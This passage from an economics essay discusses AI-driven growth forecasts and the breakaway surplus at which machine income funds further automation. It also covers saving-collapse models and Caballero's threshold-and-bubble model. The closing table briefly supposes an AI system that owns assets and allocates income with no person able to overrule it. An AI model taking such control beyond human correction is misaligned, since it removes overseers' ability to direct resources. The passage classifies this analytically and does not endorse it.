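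Jones and Tonetti get their 2075 figure by assuming that AI continues the pattern of past automation, an assumption many AI researchers reject. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks. A σ of 0.3 limits what machines can achieve while some tasks remain human, but it does not determine how quickly machines will take over those tasks.

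Davidson and colleagues answer the objection the same way. Bottlenecks make a given stock of AI workers less valuable over time, but explosive growth remains possible if machines take over new tasks fast enough. Their threshold then becomes a minimum speed of automation, and 13 per cent is no longer enough.

A model with bottlenecks can produce very fast growth well before full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations with GATE, the AI automation model described earlier, in which tasks substitute poorly for one another. Growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 per cent.

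One possible reason is that a large one-off gain looks like rapid growth while it is happening. In Korinek and Suh's production function, with σ at GATE's central value of about 0.61, raising β from zero to 30 per cent and supplying unlimited machines would multiply output by 2.5, as much as five years of growth at 20 per cent a year. Output would then stop growing unless machines took over more tasks.

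### The forecasts side by side

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). By 2035 the difference would be worth nearly a quadrillion dollars. Much of this gap arises because forecasters disagree about the share of work that machines will take over.

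The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed for *Fortune*, expects firms to find it profitable to automate only about 5 per cent of tasks in the near term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation much earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey that asked economists and AI experts to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* summarises an essay that argues against growth forecasts common among people who work on AI, such as 10 to 15 per cent a year from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and economies that double every year from Sholto Douglas, a researcher there.

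The most detailed scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, a research group at Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030, but gives no probabilities for them.

| Source | Growth or gain in output | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, reporting Acemoglu | Output 1 to 1.5% higher in total | Forecast |
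| Marginal Revolution | 3.5% a year by 2050 if AI advances extremely fast | Expert survey |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | 2.5% a year in 2075 | Simulation |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like progress | Nearly 10% a year in 2040 | Simulation |
| OODA Loop | 10% a year or more extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years | Summary of an essay |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | 15% a year in 2030 | Scenario |
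| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Personal forecast |

Jones and Tonetti's figures come from a March 2026 draft, in which they warn that the numbers may change. In July, Bayesian Investor gave Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario as 13 per cent growth by 2040.

The survey's growth forecast is surprisingly low. Even when told to assume AI progress that they might otherwise have doubted, respondents expected growth only about one percentage point above the 2.4 per cent of 2025. They must therefore expect bottlenecks or slow adoption to limit how much even very capable AI raises growth.

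In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If that share would have stayed at 60 per cent without AI, total wages are about the same as they would have been, and almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher.

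This scenario contains no tipping point of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, leave out advances in robotics, and omit some of the feedback between research and automation. Their model cannot produce explosive growth, and faster research adds less than 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme case. The 15 per cent comes from machines taking over a large amount of existing work within a few years. To keep growing that fast, the economy would need more tasks to automate, eventually including physical ones.

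This paper shares one co-author, Korinek, with the paper behind the 13 per cent result and another, Jones, with the paper on weak links. The same economists can therefore reach very different growth rates by changing their assumptions about bottlenecks, feedback and the speed of automation.

We could not tell from a few years of growth figures which assumptions are right. Growth of 15 per cent in 2030 could be a one-off gain, and growth of 3 per cent could be the early part of an explosion that takes decades. Estimating the strength of the research loop would be more informative, but the data needed are mostly private. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

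## When income from machines can pay for more machines

A robot factory that can build a copy of itself still needs someone to pay for the copy. Its owners may reinvest their profits, or they may borrow from households that save part of their wages. An economy can therefore achieve technical self-replication without financial self-sufficiency, or the reverse. If the owners of a fully automated factory spend everything it earns, it can copy itself only as fast as wage earners lend them the money. Conversely, a software company might pay for all its data centres out of profits while people still build them.

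In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define breakaway as the point at which saving from machine and capital income covers the investment that continued automation needs. Trammell's supply-chain measure tracks who receives the money spent on a machine, whereas breakaway depends on what the recipients do with it.

### The breakaway surplus

The model has three inputs: ordinary capital K, human labour L, and AI capital Λ, which Edhan and Hellman call artificial labour because it does people's work but its owners can buy more of it. People and AI capital together supply labour services M:

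M = [(1 − β)·h·L^((σ−1)/σ) + β·Λ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Ordinary capital then combines with these services in a Cobb–Douglas production function:

Y = K^π · M^(1−π)

Here β is the share of tasks that AI capital performs, and h measures how productive AI makes people at the tasks they keep. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between people and AI capital, and it must be above one in this model.

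Ordinary capital earns a fraction π of income. The remainder is labour-type income, which people and AI capital divide between them. Let φ be AI capital's share of it. Each kind of income has its own fixed saving rate: s_K for ordinary capital, s_Λ for AI capital and s_L for wages. The breakaway surplus is

B = [s_K·π + s_Λ·(1 − π)·φ]·Y − I

where I is the lowest cost of maintaining what already exists and automating further tasks at a required pace. Saving out of wages does not enter the formula. The economy has broken away when B is zero or more.

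Suppose, as an illustration, that ordinary capital earns 35 per cent of income, owners save 30 per cent of what both kinds of capital earn, and continued automation always costs 17 per cent of output. With no AI capital, owners save 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 per cent of output, which is 6.5 per cent too little. The gap closes when

0.3 × (0.35 + 0.65φ) = 0.17

so breakaway comes when AI capital earns one third of labour-type income. People still receive 43 per cent of national income at that point.

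If workers save 10 per cent of their wages, their saving exactly fills the initial gap. Total saving is then 17 per cent of output at the start, 21 per cent at breakaway and 30 per cent if AI capital ends up earning all labour-type income. Nothing changes abruptly at breakaway, when φ passes one third. Automation can then continue without workers' saving, though it may still draw on it. Breakaway is therefore not by itself a state threshold, because economies just short of it can be heading for the same outcome as economies just past it.

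In the linear model, Y = AK + BL, the tipping point depends only on parameters. Machines earn AK, so if a share s of that income is saved, it covers wear at rate δ when sA is at least δ, however many machines there are. In Edhan and Hellman's model, breakaway also depends on how far automation has already gone.

The result is sensitive to how much owners save. The table keeps the other numbers from the illustration.

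| Saving rate on capital income | AI capital's share of labour-type income at breakaway | Workers' share of national income at breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 77% | 15% |
| 25% | 51% | 32% |
| 30% | 33% | 43% |
| 40% | 12% | 58% |

If owners save less than 17 per cent of their income, no amount of automation is enough for breakaway. If they save 40 per cent, breakaway comes while workers' share of income is still close to today's level.

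### Staying past breakaway

An economy can reach breakaway and lose it again, because machines wear out and the remaining tasks may cost more to automate. Edhan and Hellman call breakaway viable if every economy that has reached it keeps it. Their viability theorem applies a 1942 result by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. Consider every combination of ordinary capital, AI capital, AI capability and automated tasks at which the surplus is exactly zero. Breakaway is viable if and only if, at each of these combinations, the economy's own movement does not reduce the surplus:

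dB/dt ≥ 0 whenever B = 0

An economy inside the boundary can never leave if it cannot move outwards at any point on the boundary. Investors who want a safety margin can apply the same test to any surplus above zero. The test is demanding because one bad point on the boundary is enough to fail it. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate whether any real economy would pass.

In the simplest case, investment keeps the existing stocks constant and automates more tasks. Each extra automated task must then add at least as much to owners' saving as to the cost of continuing. That cost can rise steeply, because the cost of automating a given percentage of all tasks rises in proportion to 1/(1 − β).

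For example, the 17 per cent might consist of 15 per cent for maintenance and 2 per cent for new automation when machines do half of all tasks. If output and maintenance stay the same, automating at the same pace costs 10 per cent of output when machines do 90 per cent of tasks, and 20 per cent when they do 95 per cent. Maintenance brings the total in the last case to 35 per cent, more than owners would save even if they received all income. This economy would break away but later need workers' money again.

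If the target each year is instead a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks, the cost of new automation does not rise. Edhan and Hellman allow for a slowing target like this, but they take the required pace as given, so their theorem can't show whether the last few tasks would be affordable.

### When automation lowers output

Automating more tasks affects owners' saving in two ways. For small changes,

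change in owners' saving = [s_K·π + s_Λ·(1 − π)·φ]·ΔY + s_Λ·(1 − π)·Y·Δφ

The ΔY term is the output effect, in which owners save more if the economy produces more. The Δφ term is the income-composition effect, in which owners also save more if a larger share of a given income goes to AI capital, because wages do not count towards breakaway.

If AI capital is scarce compared with people, giving it more tasks spreads it too thinly and total output falls. Suppose there are 0.64 units of AI capital per worker, σ is 2 and h is 1, with the same capital share and saving rate as before. In the table, output starts at 100 and the stocks of capital and labour stay constant.

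| | Machines do 40% of tasks | Machines do 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 97.2 |
| Wages | 42.4 | 35.1 |
| Income of owners | 57.6 | 62.1 |
| Saving by owners | 17.3 | 18.6 |

Lower output reduces owners' saving by 0.5, but the shift in income raises it by 1.8, for a net increase of 1.3. If the cost of continuing rises by no more than that, the economy ends up at least as far past breakaway as before, although output falls by almost 3 per cent and workers' income by 17 per cent.

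The arithmetic is sound, but firms seem to have little reason to do this. In Korinek and Suh's model, firms with 0.64 machines per worker would automate only 39 per cent of tasks, because past that point machines would be scarcer than workers relative to the tasks each does. Edhan and Hellman fix a minimum pace of automation instead of letting firms choose, and in their simplest case nobody can undo the automation. Their result therefore applies to automation that continues for some reason other than immediate profit, such as a government subsidy. It shows that such a programme could finance itself while making the country poorer.

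### More AI capital, fewer jobs

Building more AI capital, without giving it new kinds of task, always raises owners' saving, but it raises total wages only if σ is below 1/π, and lowers them if σ is above it. When π is 0.35, this threshold is about 2.9. At breakaway in the illustration, 10 per cent more AI capital raises wages by about half a per cent if σ is 2, and lowers them by about half a per cent if σ is 5. Income from machines can thus become enough to pay for more machines, without money from workers, while wages are rising.

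A larger stock of AI capital also costs more to maintain, and the added cost can exceed the extra saving. When σ is 2, a 1 per cent larger stock adds about 0.06 per cent of output to owners' saving. If the stock is worth half a year's output and a tenth of it wears out each year, maintaining the extra capital costs 0.05 per cent of output, so the economy moves slightly further past breakaway. If a fifth wears out each year, the cost is 0.10 per cent and the economy moves back. Breakaway may therefore be harder to reach in an economy whose AI capital is mostly short-lived chips than in one that relies on longer-lived robots.

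As automation nears completion, saving from wages disappears only if total wages disappear. Edhan and Hellman show that total wages disappear if people lose tasks faster than better tools and a larger economy raise the value of the tasks they keep. Jobs disappear more slowly than tasks at first, because a job survives if even one of its tasks still needs a person. If every job consists of ten tasks drawn at random, 65 per cent of jobs still need a person when machines do 90 per cent of tasks, but fewer than 10 per cent of jobs still need one when machines do 99 per cent of tasks.

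Near the end of automation, the loss of tasks to machines cuts the number of jobs and total wages in the same proportion. Pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or even rise while workers as a group have almost nothing left to save.

Investors may turn away from workers' savings before that. Edhan and Hellman consider an investor who pays an extra cost for outside money, such as fees to intermediaries, and who finds it expensive to replace that money quickly. Because wages are expected to fall, the investor does best to start cutting back while workers' savings are still worth using. This result depends on the assumed extra cost. It is also separate from breakaway, since investors might keep using workers' money when they no longer need it.

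### How saving can collapse instead

In the illustration, automation moves income from workers, who save 10 per cent of it, to owners, who save 30 per cent. Total saving falls only if output falls far enough to outweigh this shift. *Robots Are Us* (2015), a working paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, assumes the opposite pattern of saving and can produce the opposite result. In their model, better software first causes a boom, but wages later fall, and people can end up worse off in the long run than if the software had never improved.

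In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff explains the mechanism using an economy where people work when young, either writing code or doing something only people can do, such as serving as priests. When old, they live off their savings and leave nothing to their children. Then a breakthrough makes code last longer. Firms want more programmers, wages rise in both occupations, the young save more, and the economy booms.

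But the code keeps working after the programmers who wrote it have retired or died. As code accumulates, firms need fewer new programmers and wages fall. The young can then save less, while the old spend what they saved, so the capital stock shrinks. If it shrinks enough, output ends up lower than before the breakthrough, even though the code is better. Kotlikoff describes this as demand limiting supply. The demand that falls short is for capital goods, which only the young can buy in this economy.

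A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much depends on who saves. It assumes that output is A·K^(1/3), where K is capital. Better code raises A by 10 per cent and lowers wages from 60 to 40 per cent of income, with the difference going to owners of old code. Each generation's capital is a fixed fraction of the wages its members earned when young, ignoring any savings spent on the code itself.

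Output rises by 10 per cent straight away. One generation later the capital stock is 27 per cent smaller and output is about 1 per cent below its original level, and output eventually settles 6 per cent below that level. If owners of code instead save the same fraction of their income from it as workers save of their wages, moving income from wages to code leaves total saving unchanged. With the same technology, output then ends up 15 per cent above its original level.

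In *Robots Are Us*, s_K and s_Λ are zero because the owners of capital and code are old and spend everything. The breakaway surplus B is therefore negative, whatever machines can do. Breakaway is possible in Edhan and Hellman's model because they assume that owners always save part of their income.

Related models support this reading. Sachs and co-authors note that a falling labour share is unlikely to matter much in a model with a single household that lives forever, but can have important effects on investment if workers and owners consume at different rates. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of the model, small improvements in robots leave people worse off in the long run, while large ones leave them better off. Redistribution between generations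 can ensure that everyone gains.

### Why the young may be unable to buy the machines

The problem is older than the debate about AI. In *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* (1992), Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli study economies in which each generation works, saves for old age and dies. They prove that long-run growth is zero if there is one kind of good and no increasing returns to scale, because the young never earn enough to buy a large capital stock.

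The linear model's condition for unlimited growth, that sA exceeds δ, assumes that people save a fraction of all income, including what machines earn. If only the young save, they can save only from their wages, which stay at B however many machines there are. The capital stock can then never be worth more than one generation's wages, so growth stops even if machines are self-replicating and extremely productive.

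Jones and Manuelli find two ways to restart growth that bear on AI. One is to give the young some of the income from capital. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar saved in youth earns three more by retirement, and that the young save half of whatever they receive. Taxing those earnings at more than two thirds and giving the revenue to the young would restart growth, provided the tax did not discourage saving. In practice it might discourage saving, and in *Finite Lifetimes and Growth* sufficiently high tax rates reduce growth. This argument is very different from Albrecht's case against taxing capital, in which owners respond to the tax by accumulating less and wages suffer.

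The young could also keep adding to the capital stock, without earning more, if capital goods became cheaper. If robots halved in price every ten years, the same wage would buy eight times as many after thirty years. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, which makes this plausible for AI capital, though less so for buildings and power stations.

### Which savers are realistic

Kotlikoff argues that economists often reach optimistic conclusions by assuming that people care about their descendants as much as about themselves. Under that assumption, owners who gain from automation leave their wealth to children who can't find work. Kotlikoff sees hardly any evidence of such widespread altruism in rich countries, and points to the public debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind.

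But Kotlikoff also expects ownership of code to be highly concentrated, and accepts that some owners may have more than they can spend in a lifetime. In his account, these owners would move their wealth abroad and leave it to their heirs to spend over time. This weakens the argument for collapse, which depends on each generation spending everything it owns. Someone with a billion dollars of AI capital could die with most of it unspent without being altruistic. The life-cycle model fits households with modest savings better than it fits the people likely to own most AI capital, so a positive saving rate seems to me the safer assumption for those owners. It is much less clear how high that rate would be or whether it would last.

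Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets households choose how much to save rather than assuming fixed rates. Households can move between low-skilled and high-skilled work, and they save partly because they can't buy insurance against losing their skills. Automation lowers the long-run capital stock from 2.54 to 2.04 in an adverse scenario and raises it to 4.14 in one with larger productivity gains. Even in the second scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 per cent less than they would without automation.

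The adverse scenario assumes that automation displaces more low-skilled work and makes old equipment obsolete much faster. This raises depreciation from 6 to 19 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent in the other scenario. Domestic households receive 45 per cent of the profits from automation in both, so ownership does not explain the difference between the scenarios.

Retraining strongly affects the outcome. The adverse scenario also assumes that automation makes it harder to move into skilled work and easier to fall out of it. Removing that assumption while keeping the same amount of automation brings the final capital stock to 2.69, higher than without automation, though consumption is still 29 per cent lower. Bayraktar presents these as scenarios, not estimates, and a rough comparison with US data places today's economy near the boundary between them.

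Saving rates could also rise as people become wealthier, and an economy may then have more than one stable steady state. Edhan and Hellman fix the rates to separate the output effect from the income-composition effect. They can therefore calculate what a given set of saving rates would pay for, but not whether automation would change those rates.

### Foreign money and human owners

Edhan and Hellman also leave out foreign investment. Suppose AI capital in the illustration earns only a sixth of labour-type income. Owners then save 13.75 per cent of output, 3.25 per cent less than automation needs. Foreign lenders could cover the difference even if domestic workers saved nothing, although some of the later profits would go abroad. Domestic owners could also invest their savings in other countries' machines, leaving too little money for automation in a country that seemed to have passed the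 tipping point. The world cannot borrow from outside, so the condition applies more cleanly to the world than to a single country.

Existing models with several countries address other questions. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the world into 17 regions, each of which adopts new technology when it is profitable. Nobody appears to have calculated a breakaway surplus for a model of this kind.

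Capital can also become financially independent of wages while people still control it. Edhan and Hellman classify saving by the type of income it comes from, not by who receives that income. When a nurse's pension fund reinvests its dividends, that counts as saving out of capital income and brings breakaway closer, even if the nurse saves nothing out of wages. AI systems may operate all the machines while people own the machines and decide how to use the proceeds. In the illustration, if those people chose to save 15 per cent of their capital income instead of 30 per cent, the economy could not break away at any level of automation.

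## Two stable economies and the threshold between them

Edhan and Hellman's model of breakaway holds saving rates fixed. If owners instead become more willing to save as they grow richer, an economy with little AI capital may stay at that level, while an otherwise identical one with slightly more keeps accumulating capital until it settles at a higher level. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, builds a model with this property and asks whether an overpriced stock market could move an economy from the lower level to the higher one. The July 2026 version of the paper reverses one of the main results of the January version.

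### What capital pays

The model uses a Cobb–Douglas production function that combines ordinary equipment with labour. People supply one unit of labour in total, and each unit of AI capital adds γ units that are perfect substitutes for human labour. A cap on how much AI capital the economy can use represents limits on data, electricity or organisations' ability to absorb the technology.

The payout, d, is the yearly income from one unit of capital before depreciation. As the total capital stock K grows, the payout passes through three ranges:

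- **Before AI deployment**, people are cheaper than AI, so owners buy only ordinary equipment. The payout falls because each new machine has fewer people to work with it.
- **During deployment**, wages are high enough to make AI capital worth buying. Owners add AI capital and ordinary equipment together, so the amount of equipment per unit of labour stays constant and the payout stops falling.
- **After saturation**, AI capital has reached its maximum. Owners can add only ordinary equipment, and the payout falls again.

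In the middle range, a unit of capital earns as much as the labour that a unit of AI capital replaces would earn in wages. This return would be flat under any production function with constant returns to scale, not just the assumed Cobb–Douglas form.

### What owners require

Workers in the model own nothing and spend all their wages. Owners care about consumption, but they also value wealth for its own sake, and θ measures how strongly. (This θ is unrelated to the one in Binder's saving calculation.) When their wealth W is constant, the return they require is

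R = ρ/(1 + θW)

where ρ is the rate at which they discount the future. If ρ is 6 per cent and θ is 0.1, owners with almost no wealth require nearly 6 per cent a year, while owners with a wealth of 10 accept 3 per cent. Caballero takes this pattern from work by the economist Ludwig Straub, in which richer households spend less of each extra dollar. That supports the direction of the effect, but the formula also implies that the required return keeps falling towards zero however rich owners become, which is a much stronger claim.

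Investment depends on asset prices. Let q be the market price of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it, a ratio known as Tobin's q. Capital then grows at the rate

(dK/dt)/K = ψ ln q − δ

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to the price. Capital stays constant at the price q̄ = e^(δ/ψ), where investment just covers depreciation. If ψ is 0.4, a price 10 per cent above q̄ makes the capital stock grow by 3.8 per cent a year. Every steady state has the same price, q̄, so any price above it must be temporary.

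At that price, owners' wealth is q̄K. For owners to keep holding a unit of capital, its payout must cover depreciation and the return they require, so its carrying cost is

Φ(K) = q̄[δ + ρ/(1 + θq̄K)]

The carrying cost falls as capital accumulates because owners become richer and accept lower returns. Caballero says AI strengthens this effect by shifting income from workers to owners. In the formula, however, the required return depends only on owners' wealth. AI contributes by keeping the payout from falling while that wealth grows.

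### Three crossings

The economy is in a steady state wherever the payout equals the carrying cost. With suitable parameter values, this happens three times. The payout starts high and falls below the carrying cost before AI deployment begins. It then stays flat while the carrying cost continues to fall, so the two become equal again. After saturation, the payout falls faster than the carrying cost, and they become equal a third time.

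Caballero's illustrative numbers give the following steady states. Output and wages are relative to the low state.

| | Low state | Middle state | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Output | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| Wage | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 65% | 62% |

The low state is stable. If the economy has slightly more capital than 1.15, the payout is below the carrying cost, so the price of capital drops below q̄ and the stock shrinks back. The high state is stable for the same reason.

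The same forces push the economy away from the middle state, where capital is 1.28. With slightly more capital, the payout is unchanged, but owners are richer and accept a lower return. They bid the price above q̄, investment exceeds depreciation, and the extra capital makes them richer still. With slightly less capital, owners require a higher return than capital pays, so the price drops and the stock shrinks. The middle state is therefore a state threshold, like the value 0.3 in the toy equation at the start.

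Setting the flat payout equal to the carrying cost and solving for K gives its location:

K_M = [q̄ρ/(d − q̄δ) − 1]/(θq̄)

Here d is the payout during deployment. In a separate illustration with q̄ = 1.05, ρ = 0.06, δ = 0.05, θ = 0.1 and d = 0.0875, the threshold is at a capital stock of about 7.6. Raising d to 0.0975 halves the threshold to about 3.8. The threshold is this sensitive because most of the payout only replaces worn-out capital, so a payout 11 per cent higher leaves 29 per cent more after depreciation. With d at 0.0875 and q̄ unchanged, increasing depreciation from 5 to 5.5 per cent a year raises the threshold to about 10.6.

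The amount of usable AI capital matters because the formula applies only if K_M falls within the deployment range. If AI capital reaches its maximum too early, the payout starts falling again before the carrying cost matches it, and neither the middle nor the high state exists. In Caballero's example, AI at its maximum does as much work as 7 per cent of the human workforce. The high state would disappear if that figure were below about 2.5 per cent, so a lasting limit on capacity could in principle rule it out.

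In this model, two stable economies require the saving motive as well as AI that does people's work. If θ is zero, owners require the same return, ρ, however rich they are, and the carrying cost is a horizontal line at q̄(δ + ρ). The payout never rises as capital accumulates, so it crosses that line only once, unless the line happens to lie exactly on the flat part of the payout schedule.

### Why foresight does not lead to the high state

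Capital takes time to build, but its price can jump overnight. Investors who knew about the high state might therefore seem able to bid up the price of capital and trigger enough investment to justify the higher price.

In the July version this does not work. Between the low state and the threshold, capital bought at q̄ yields less than owners require. Anyone who paid more than q̄ would get an even lower yield, and would need the price to keep rising to make up the difference. But a higher price also draws more output into investment, leaving owners less to consume and eventually nothing. Investors who foresee this refuse to pay the higher price, so the economy stays in the low state. The proof relies on assumptions about the paths that prices and capital can follow. Caballero checks these assumptions numerically for the example but does not derive them in general.

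Caballero's January version had reached the opposite conclusion. In it, investors who all expected the high state could rationally pay the prices that would take the economy there, and a loss of confidence along the way could cause a self-fulfilling crash. The conclusions differ because the two versions treat owners' consumption differently. The January version sets it with a fixed rule based on wealth. Since the June revision, owners consume only what is left of their income after investment, so the extra investment in a boom comes out of their consumption.

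This changes what happens near the middle state. With the January equations and numbers, paths spiral outwards from it, so the path to the high state can wind back to smaller capital stocks. An economy in that region has two possible futures, depending on what investors expect. With the July equations, paths cannot spiral near the middle state. If investors price capital correctly, the capital stock alone determines where the economy ends up, so only this version has a clean threshold in the capital stock.

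The January version is closer to older theories of how poor countries industrialise. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued for what economists now call a big push. A new factory may find too few customers if it is the only one, but many factories built together can succeed because their workers buy each other's products. Each firm therefore builds if it expects the others to. *Speculative Growth* (Caballero, Farhi and Hammour, 2006) applied a related idea to financial markets. In that paper, optimism about cheap future funding supports high share prices and rapid expansion, and the expansion then helps make funding cheap. In the July version of the AI model, by contrast, investors have to be wrong for a while.

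### Optimism as a bridge

Suppose investors believe that capital will earn x more per year than it really does. They pay more for it, and the higher price raises investment. During deployment, the least optimism that keeps the economy moving towards the high state is

x* = θ(d − q̄δ)(K_M − K)

This requirement shrinks to zero as the capital stock approaches the threshold, because the owners' growing wealth gradually replaces the effect of the mistaken belief. Before deployment, the requirement stays at the level it has when deployment begins, which is only 0.29 percentage points a year in Caballero's example.

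The belief also has to last. Investors watch actual returns, which do not confirm it, and revise it downwards along the path

x₀/(1 + ht)

where x₀ is the initial belief, t is time in years and h is the initial speed of learning. Caballero compares two booms that both start with investors expecting an extra 5 percentage points a year, about 17 times the minimum. When the belief takes twenty years to halve, capital passes the threshold in time. When it takes one year, the boom fails. If investors learn fast enough, no amount of initial optimism will do, because owners cannot invest more than their whole income and the capital stock can grow only so fast.

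Prices eventually fall whether the boom succeeds or fails. The outcome depends on how much capital the economy has when the mistaken optimism ends. If it ended when the capital stock was 1.29, the price would fall only to a level that still supported investment, and the capital stock would keep growing to 1.53. If it ended at 1.27, the price would fall below q̄, owners would replace less capital than wore out, and the stock would shrink back to 1.15.

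Other temporary boosts to investment could substitute for optimism. A one-off gift of machines that enlarged the capital stock by 12 per cent would move the low-state economy permanently past the threshold, whereas in the linear model such a gift had no lasting effect.

This account implausibly assumes that investors revise their belief continuously, yet always price capital as if their current belief would never change. Investors who knew their belief might soon change would probably pay less for capital, and the boom would be weaker.

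### Workers and owners

Wages in the model depend on the amount of ordinary equipment per unit of labour, human and artificial combined. They rise before deployment, stay flat during it and rise again after saturation. In the example, wages are about 3.5 per cent higher in the high state than in the low one. Output is 11 per cent higher, so workers' share of income falls from 67 to 62 per cent.

Wages never drop below their starting level, even if the boom fails, because the capital stock never falls below its low-state level. Owners bear the cost. They consume less during the boom to pay for the investment, and they hold the overpriced assets when the correction comes.

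This protection for workers depends on the model's assumptions that everyone always has a job, nobody borrows and there are no banks. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman expects that the collapse of an AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, with unemployment staying high for several years. The model can't be used to argue against this forecast, because it rules out unemployment by assumption.

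### How long the threshold would last

Caballero states that the figures are illustrative and not calibrated to any real economy. Small changes to them would remove one of the two stable states. If each unit of AI capital did 3.5 per cent more work, deployment would begin before the economy reached the low state, and the low state would disappear. If each unit did about 5 per cent less, the high state would disappear. An increase in depreciation from 5 to 5.2 per cent a year would also remove the high state. The low state is more robust under the January numbers, where AI capital would have to do almost 20 per cent more work to remove it.

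In the May version, Caballero shows that government deficits and higher borrowing costs for AI firms can also remove the high state, because both raise the return that capital must earn. The state threshold therefore exists only between two parameter thresholds. Beyond one of them, every economy ends up with little AI capital, and beyond the other, every economy ends up with a lot.

This weakens the case that an economy needs a bubble. If AI keeps improving, the low state may disappear even without a bubble, and ordinary profit-seeking investment would then take the economy to the high state. A boom would only bring that outcome sooner. The threefold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues reported make a margin of 3.5 or even 20 per cent look small. But rapid progress also makes existing chips obsolete sooner, which in the model works against the high state.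 Without measurements of both effects, we can't say which is larger, or whether any real economy is now between the two parameter thresholds.

The high state is also far from an economy of self-replicating machines. In the example, AI does the work of 7 per cent of the workforce, and growth stops once the economy reaches the high state because Caballero caps the amount of AI capital. Without a cap, the payout would never start falling again, and an economy past the threshold would keep accumulating capital and growing forever, as in the AK case, instead of settling into a second steady state. Nothing in the model determines how high the cap is.

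Owners in the model are identical and hold the same beliefs. In a real market, pessimists can sell to optimists, and optimists can borrow to buy more. Borrowing could make a boom larger, but it could also force firms to cut investment when prices fall.

### The share-price falls of late 2026

In early November 2026, Krugman reported that shares in the largest data-centre companies had fallen 27 per cent from their peak, and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive. He added that this might not be a real turning point.

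Caballero's model does not explain these falls. They also do not test it, because the model predicts a drop in prices after both successful and failed booms. Later investment would be more informative. After the correction, firms on the successful path keep adding capital, while those on the failed path stop replacing some of what wears out. Even that evidence would be hard to interpret, because companies might cut investment for many reasons unrelated to a threshold.

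Interest rates are similarly ambiguous. In the model, they rise during the boom, when investment competes for funds, and end up lower once owners are richer. According to Mint's September 2026 column *Chaos ahead?*, data-centre building is a major reason for the rise in US interest rates. But a large government deficit was also pushing them up, and any investment boom might do the same, even if the economy had no high state to move towards.

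Economists disagree about whether there is a bubble. In *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) discusses the question with Jared Bernstein, who says AI is probably a bubble, and Jason Furman, who takes different sides on different days. Bernstein also worries that companies that once paid for data centres with their own cash now borrow much more. Caballero's July version leaves out this kind of risk. If a fall in prices led to defaults and made borrowing more expensive for years, it could remove the high state itself, and an economy that had already passed the threshold could slide back.

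Past bubbles have sometimes left useful things behind. Janeway, in *Cuando estalle la burbuja de la IA*, contrasts the speculation that paid for railways, the American electricity grid and the internet with the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, which added nothing to the economy's capacity to produce. But useful leftovers are not evidence of a state threshold, because even in an economy with only one steady state, a railway can carry trains for decades after its first investors have lost their money. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than railways, so if the boom fails, the chips it leaves behind will not stay useful for long.

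## Who owns the machines and who operates them

The owners in Caballero's model are people, as they are in every growth model described so far. But AI systems could run most of the world's machines without owning any, and an AI system could control a fortune without running a single machine. There are four main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Who decides how to use the income |
|---|---|---|
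| People own and operate | A family runs its own bakery | The family |
| People own, AI operates | A pension fund owns a warehouse that AI systems run | The fund's trustees |
| A company holds the assets and nobody actively controls it | Software reinvests the profits under old instructions, and the shareholders never vote | Nobody, until a shareholder steps in |
| AI owns | An AI system chooses between more chips, land and dividends, and no person can overrule it | The AI system |

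Only the last row counts as ownership by AI in the sense used here, whether or not the law recognises it. AI can also operate machines with different degrees of autonomy. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, distinguishes a delegated agent, which makes decisions to achieve goals that people set, from an autonomous actor, which interprets or sets the goals itself. A trading algorithm is a delegated agent that picks the trades, while its owner keeps the profit.

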